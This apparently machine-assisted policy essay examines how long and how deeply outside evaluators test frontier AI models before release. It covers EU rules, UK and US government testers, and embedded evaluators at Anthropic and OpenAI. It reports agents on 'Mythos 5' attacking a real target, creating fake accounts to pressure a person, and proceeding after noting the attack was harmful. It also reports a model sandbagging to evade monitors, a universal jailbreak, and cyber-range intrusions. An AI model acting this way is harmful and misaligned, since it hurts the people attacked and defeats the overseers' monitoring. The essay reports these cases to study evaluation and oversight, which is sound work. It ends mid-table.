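Running three rounds of tests on one checkpoint would take weeks and require fine-tuning access, but outside testers of unreleased models have usually had a week or two of black-box access. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times disclosed up to April 2026, with quotations from testers' reports and from companies' system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and only spot-checked the results, so individual entries may be wrong.

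The table combines most of these entries with details from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, and from OpenAI's account of GPT-4. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time | Version and access | Where results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | METR's predecessor | – | Earlier version, no fine-tuning by the tester | OpenAI's system card |
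| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access to a February checkpoint | Google's technical report |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 and 12 days | – | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | METR's report and OpenAI's system card |
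| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Under a week | Early snapshot | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | – | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | – | Anthropic's system card |
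| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI; Apollo Research | 3 working days; one week; under 12 days | Two checkpoints for Apollo | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI's system card |

METR's predecessor, the evaluations team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, couldn't fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI released a different version from the one the team tested. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, so time may have been less of a problem than access.

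METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two government bodies had about a week at most with Anthropic's models. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, at what Anthropic called "fairly short notice". UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest period in the table.

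Apollo Research had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6 to reach a conclusion. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Its testing couldn't have helped a regulator prove that the model was dangerous or a developer prove that it was safe, so whichever of them had the burden of persuasion would have lost on that point.

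Outside safety testing can also finish before public release but after a company has deployed the model broadly to its own staff. The Future of Life Institute found that this happened with GPT-5.

### The EU Code's 20 business days

For comparison, Appendix 3.4 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is worded more cautiously and describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

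No test in the table clearly lasted that long. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly 20 business days before the release, but delivered preliminary results four business days before it. miclchen found no public information on whether METR's access continued until release day.

The Future of Life Institute reports longer periods at two other companies. Google DeepMind gave an outside tester more than three weeks but no more than five, and xAI gave one more than five weeks. Neither company named its testers, so it is hard for others to find out how the testers used the time.

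A test shorter than 20 days doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because that figure applies to "most" cases and a narrow test may need less time. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company also doesn't need an outside assessment if it has already proven the model comparably safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The first exception requires the company to prove its case before it can skip the outside assessment. The second excuses the company if there is a shortage of evaluators, even though nobody outside has produced any evidence. A stricter rule would delay the release until an evaluator was available.

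The Code's examples of adequate access go well beyond what most testers have had. They include activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which log-probabilities come), the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also have relevant training data, earlier test results, computing budgets and engineering support. The deepest technical access that OpenAI and xAI reported giving outsiders in 2025 was to a helpful-only or base model without filters. Google DeepMind reported black-box access with the filters off.

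Google DeepMind and xAI also capped the number of queries, although testers had higher limits than ordinary customers. Caps matter more when time is short. If a cap allowed 100 attempts at a task each day, a tester could make 300 attempts in three days and 2,000 in 20 days.

Under the Code, companies also agree not to undermine a test by storing or analysing the evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the evaluator's private test.

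Charnock and colleagues identify several reasons developers may resist giving more access. Longer tests take up staff time and can interfere with release schedules. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They argue that companies can probably manage these problems with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. That seems plausible for security, but these measures wouldn't give testers more time before a fixed release date.

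### An early version or the final one

Testers have so little time partly because the version a company releases is ready only shortly before the launch. Suppose a company finishes a model's main training on 1 April and plans to release it on 1 June. In the meantime, it trains the model to use tools and refuse harmful requests, and adjusts its filters. Testers who start with the April version have two months, but their results may not apply to the released model. If they wait for the final version, they may receive it on 25 May and have only a week.

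Testers can start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version. This works if later changes are small, but the tester needs a way to know that they are. The company would have to postpone the release by about three weeks to give testers a full 20 business days with the final version.

Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results and compared the snapshots the testers had used with the final versions. This helps connect the snapshots to the released model, but the evidence about the released model still comes from the developer. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final checkpoint.

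UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, show how results can differ between versions. AISI used The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as simulated networks with weaknesses that a model has to exploit in sequence. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

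If the threshold had been success in half of all attempts, ten attempts would have been too few to show which side of it either version was on, even though the April result was below half and the May result above. By a standard method for small samples, the 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for the April version and 31% to 83% for the May version. If both versions had the same success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

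More attempts would have helped. With a 30% success rate over 40 attempts, the upper bound for the April version would have been about 45%, which is under the threshold if there is no allowance for under-elicitation. But this still wouldn't have shown whether the May version was too.

The range was also easier to attack than a well-defended network, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. UK AISI limited its conclusion about a later model in a similar way. It said Opus 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once the model had gained access, as thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*.

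If a test leads the developer to change a model's safeguards, the tester needs more time to check the new version. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that the launch version had blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak in OpenAI's own testing campaigns. But UK AISI couldn't properly test whether the final configuration worked. Transformer complains that the public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim. The complaint is fair on this point, even though the fix may have worked.

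### What government testers can obtain

Both UK AISI and CAISI have tested models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

UK AISI has also had access to the raw written reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the institute used this reasoning to study an incident from August 2026. Agents running on the model had submitted malicious code to a real target and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. UK AISI recreated the situation and repeatedly edited the model's summary of earlier events to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test, but the attack rate didn't fall. The model sometimes wrote that the attack would be harmful and then carried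 it out.

An investigation like this would be hard to fit into three working days. Written reasoning may also become less useful to testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers push it to evade the company's monitors, can sandbag without being caught. This doesn't mean Astra would sandbag unprompted, but it makes reading the reasoning a weaker safeguard.

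Fine-tuning did better in the experiments on hidden abilities, but CAISI's public statement on its agreements doesn't mention fine-tuning or copies of the weights. CAISI may have had more access than it disclosed, especially in classified testing.

Testers can get both access and time without an agreement if a developer publishes the model's weights. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Once the weights are published, anyone can fine-tune the model, but nobody can recall the copies if a test then finds a dangerous ability.

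Testers can establish that a model has a dangerous ability without fine-tuning it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) covers UK AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attack. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but its failures are weaker evidence about its abilities because, according to UK AISI, better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve results.

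Zero Energy was still easier to attack than some real networks. It had automated protection but no security team to respond, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

These tests cost little but took a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, and each success cost $429. Testers can run several attempts at once, but if they find a fault in the test, a corrected result may take almost two more days. UK AISI found that a router error had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A three-day test would leave little time to fix an error like that and run the test again.

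### Voluntary agreements

Neither government body can compel a company to provide a model under its current agreements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the American agreements began in August 2024 as legally non-binding memoranda with the two companies. They covered testing before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The later agreements with five companies are also voluntary, and Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing.

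In June 2026, an executive order created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. If these are calendar days, that is 20 to 22 business days, so the order's maximum is close to the minimum appropriate for most tests under the EU Code.

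The order applies to models above a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and the Federation objects that no outside expert can catch errors. The secrecy also puts most of the burden of proof on the government, because a developer can't easily show that its model is under a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

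Britain's access was easy to interrupt. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

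*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days and stresses that UK AISI has no legal power to demand models. By 12 October, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue but said people should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

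According to the asymmetry argument, developers control outside testing, but in this case a foreign government also had some control. If a regulator loses access because of that government, treating the missing evidence as a refusal by the developer would be unfair. A rule could still require the developer to wait for the test, but would need a justification other than the developer's conduct.

### Money and staff

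CAISI, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. Divided equally among the five companies with agreements, that would be $2 million each. Brundage and colleagues estimated that continuous access with specialised technical checks costs several million dollars a year, so CAISSI probably couldn't afford that kind of audit at all five companies, even if they offered the access.

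CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. More recently, the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

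Private companies may supply some of the missing capacity. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

UK AISI is better funded than its small US counterpart, although the leading frontier developers are in the United States and Britain has no major one of its own. The British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting highly skilled staff despite paying less than private companies, but warn against overstretching them.

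### What would have helped

A legal right to deeper access might have let GPT-4's testers fine-tune the model. A British law granting that right might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could have kept the model out of the country. Deeper access would have helped less when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 and UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's final safeguards, because both mainly needed the developers to delay release until the tests were finished. CAISI would benefit most from better funding, since developers already give it models with reduced safeguards.

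As with fine-tuning, the burden of persuasion affects how much time developers will want to give testers. A developer that bears the burden could delay its own release by handing the model over late, while one that doesn't loses nothing by waiting until three days before launch. A compulsory testing period could also get developers to hand models over earlier, without changing who bears the burden, but someone would still have to decide what happens if the results are unclear when the period ends.

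The public record is too incomplete to say how common each problem is. miclchen's compilation gives the testing time for only two of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. Many of the compilation's entries come from METR, which often publishes its own reports. Anthropic's short testing times are known because it disclosed them, whereas the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined.

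Companies also influence which results become public. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish confidential pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system cards. Unfavorable results can still become public. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and built a working attack. But a tester who found nothing clear in a few days may have little to publish, so the public record could understate how often tests are inconclusive. Companies could correct this with little effort by listing every outside test of a model, with the version, dates and form of access.

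## Evaluators placed inside the companies in 2026

An evaluator who works at a company for months can read its files, question its staff and spend more time on its models than a tester who receives a model a week before launch. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators. The arrangements that followed are the closest thing so far to a trial of deep access. They are imperfect evidence on this question because most concern how models behave and how the companies monitor them, and few concern a capability threshold.

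On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the leading companies. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

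Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in private, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

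### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment, and compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. As reported, the arrangement comes close to the standard for embedded evaluators described earlier.

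Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is in the third, and evaluators in the first two get less. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

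SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. That chapter bears much more directly on a capability threshold than most of what embedded evaluators study. If SecureBio decided that Anthropic had underestimated a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, it would need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

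### OpenAI's pilot and the November agreements

OpenAI had tried a small version of this before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

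OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a short summary meant that little had gone wrong or that OpenAI had removed the worst parts.

Outsiders had even less time to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six days in the end. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the resulting report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions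 had stayed the same.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. That is a great improvement on the fewer than 12 days it had with Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

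1. Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

A developer would want to make all four claims in a safety case, and OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its safety cases. Apollo's job is to check whether the evidence supports the claims. A developer's burden of proof would divide the work in much the same way, with the company making a claim and an outsider testing it. However, nothing in the agreement stops a release if Apollo finds the evidence too weak.

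METR plans two assessments, one of them on misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of training, tests and monitoring. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

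The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work could make models safer, but a regulator would learn little from it about whether OpenAI had met its burden of proof.

| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, under the November agreements |
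|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves the individual staff |
| Who sets the scope? | METR chooses its methods and criteria, but three kinds of information are off limits | OpenAI agrees a scope with each organisation; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Who controls publication? | METR publishes, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and they can explain the effect |
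| Who pays? | METR takes no payment, but companies give it access and computing credit | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |

### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

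Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company would have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. He himself was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible organisations, but he thought the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. More than 200 researchers had already signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

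OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

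The critics are right about the label, since Transluce says it won't have employee-like access. Whether its access is enough depends on the question. Transluce probably doesn't need Slack to judge whether a deception test is good. Slack could matter more for checking Apollo's third claim, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, because the first sign of a problem might be an employee complaining to a colleague that an agent had done something odd.

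### Which controls the companies keep

The asymmetry argument relies partly on developers' control over outside testing. Embedded evaluators have reduced that control at both companies, more so at Anthropic. But each company still chose its evaluators, decided when they could start and drew up the terms with them.

OpenAI also keeps some control over what counts as evidence. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo can publish this if it can confirm it from the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

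This rule makes sense because an engineer can be mistaken and a casual remark isn't a finding. But it also limits the adverse inference auditors could draw from a refusal. The public would know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not whether it was a trivial detail or two days without monitoring. A regulator that could see the engineer's statement could judge much better what the refusal meant.

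Transluce has better terms for refusals. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, so the public will still depend on OpenAI for information about them. The committee will receive the complete findings, but it is part of OpenAI's governance.

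Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. OpenAI will therefore know what six weeks of access revealed before it finally decides how much access to give next time. It would have more reason to be generous if it liked the first report.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before any of its staff were based at the company. It lists two reviews, from October 2025 and March 2026, of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model would undermine its developer's work. Also in March, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

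METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, bears more directly on the burden of proof. It covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which concerns the risk that AI systems speed up the development of still more powerful ones. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so, according to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

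METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the broad answers it allowed. It also pointed to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The sample size alone is a serious problem, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of a much larger staff could disagree. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

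METR had shown that Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6's safety was weak, but not that the model was dangerous. That might have been enough to hold the model back if Anthropic had carried the burden of persuasion before an outside regulator, but the review would have changed nothing if the regulator had carried it. In practice, no decision depended on the review, because Anthropic had released the model three months earlier.

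METR had much deeper access for its next report. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it published its conclusions on 5 November. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the new embedded team. Even so, the study is the best available example of what an outsider can learn inside a frontier company.

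METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and helped collect and analyse the data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

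METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. On an index of benchmark scores, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

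Employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company as much. It had been just as sceptical in May of a staff survey that supported a reassuring conclusion.

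### Could Anthropic have proved this itself?

A regulator could have asked Anthropic for most of what METR found. The company already had the data, and had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. So Anthropic could have supplied everything the report establishes under a duty to produce evidence.

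METR added an independent reading of the evidence. It compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", which a company is unlikely to volunteer about its own report. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had said in that report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, which compares progress with an earlier period and extends to October.

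Access to unreleased models also mattered. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Evaluators could not have filled this gap by prompting or fine-tuning Anthropic's public models.

But 11 weeks of what METR called "unprecedented access" didn't remove the inconclusive range. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards once a company was improving its models at twice the earlier rate. Anthropic couldn't prove that it was below that threshold, and a regulator couldn't prove that it was above, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The outcome would still depend on which side had the burden of persuasion.

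More access might not have helped much. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones. The earlier growth rate may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. If so, outsiders had caught up with much of what the company knew.

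Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own safety commitments. McCandlish promised a separate analysis from Anthropic, including where the company stood against that policy. An embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with the company about a threshold, but under a voluntary policy the company still decides whether to act.

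### Trade secrets and security

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public had to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, but it had no other recourse.

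McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason deserves more weight than ordinary commercial secrecy. If METR had published the methods that were speeding up Anthropic's research, other companies could have copied them, increasing the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic also had a financial interest in keeping its methods secret, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

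Companies also worry that evaluators who learn how one company trains its models might take that knowledge to a rival, even unintentionally. This could plausibly happen, since METR has people at Anthropic and is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees observe evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

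Some of this risk is fairly easy to control. The researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot used company devices on company premises. Evaluators can also run their tests through an interface on the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed for white-box access, so nobody outside needs a copy of the weights. These measures protect files better than ideas, because researchers remember what they learned after they leave. To protect ideas, companies have to rely on confidentiality terms. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

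Such protections can also weaken an assessment. An engineer may be less willing to admit in front of a colleague that a safety test was rushed, which is presumably one reason METR has asked for private interviews. A confidentiality clause can keep readers from seeing evidence they need, since a fact about how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and a sign of risk.

A company's need for secrecy is a better argument against publishing evidence than against letting a regulator see it. Transluce's full findings will go to the board committee but not to OpenAI's competitors, and a law could require companies to send similar reports to a public body. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regulator with the full METR report could at least judge whether the missing pages supported METR's conclusions. The regulator would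 need good security, because unredacted reports from every frontier company would be an obvious target for thieves.

### Few evaluators, and how they are funded

METR is involved in almost all of these arrangements. Besides its six staff at Anthropic and the two planned assessments at OpenAI, it took part in the summer pilot and the Hugging Face investigation. If companies barred evaluators from working at two of them at once, METR would need separate teams, and a small field would have fewer experienced people for each company.

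The Hugging Face investigators had too much material to read themselves. They wrote in their report that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which had worse judgment and were less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Complete access to a company's records would have made this problem worse unless the investigators also had more time or people.

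METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. ETV Bharat reports that donations fund METR. It therefore wouldn't lose a fee by criticising a company, but it could lose access to unreleased models, which it needs for much of its work. Because the companies choose their evaluators, they can influence them without paying them.

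METR's record is somewhat reassuring. METR rejected an Anthropic argument in May, and Anthropic still gave it much deeper access later in the year. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public report understated what was happening. But METR is well known, and its experience may not show how a company would treat a newer evaluator that needed the company's approval to publish. Goodfire has different incentives because it is a business with a product to sell. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the idea.

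The shortage of qualified evaluators matters for the burden of persuasion as well as the quality of the evidence. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer loses nothing when no qualified evaluator is free. Having to prove that the model is safe would give the developer a reason to help train and equip more evaluators, but also a reason to prefer lenient ones. A public body could stop the developer from picking a lenient evaluator by making the choice itself and charging the developer for the work.

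## Inspection and burden in other industries and in AI law

Anthropic compared METR's place inside the company to that of the inspectors who work permanently in large banks. American examiners have had a legal right to inspect banks' books since the 1860s, and the regulators of power plants, medicines, chemicals and cars have their own forms of access. In these industries, firms have mostly kept the duty to produce evidence even where regulators can see a great deal. The burden of persuasion varies more, often depending on whether a firm is asking for permission or a regulator is trying to revoke it.

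| Industry | What the regulator can see or test | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
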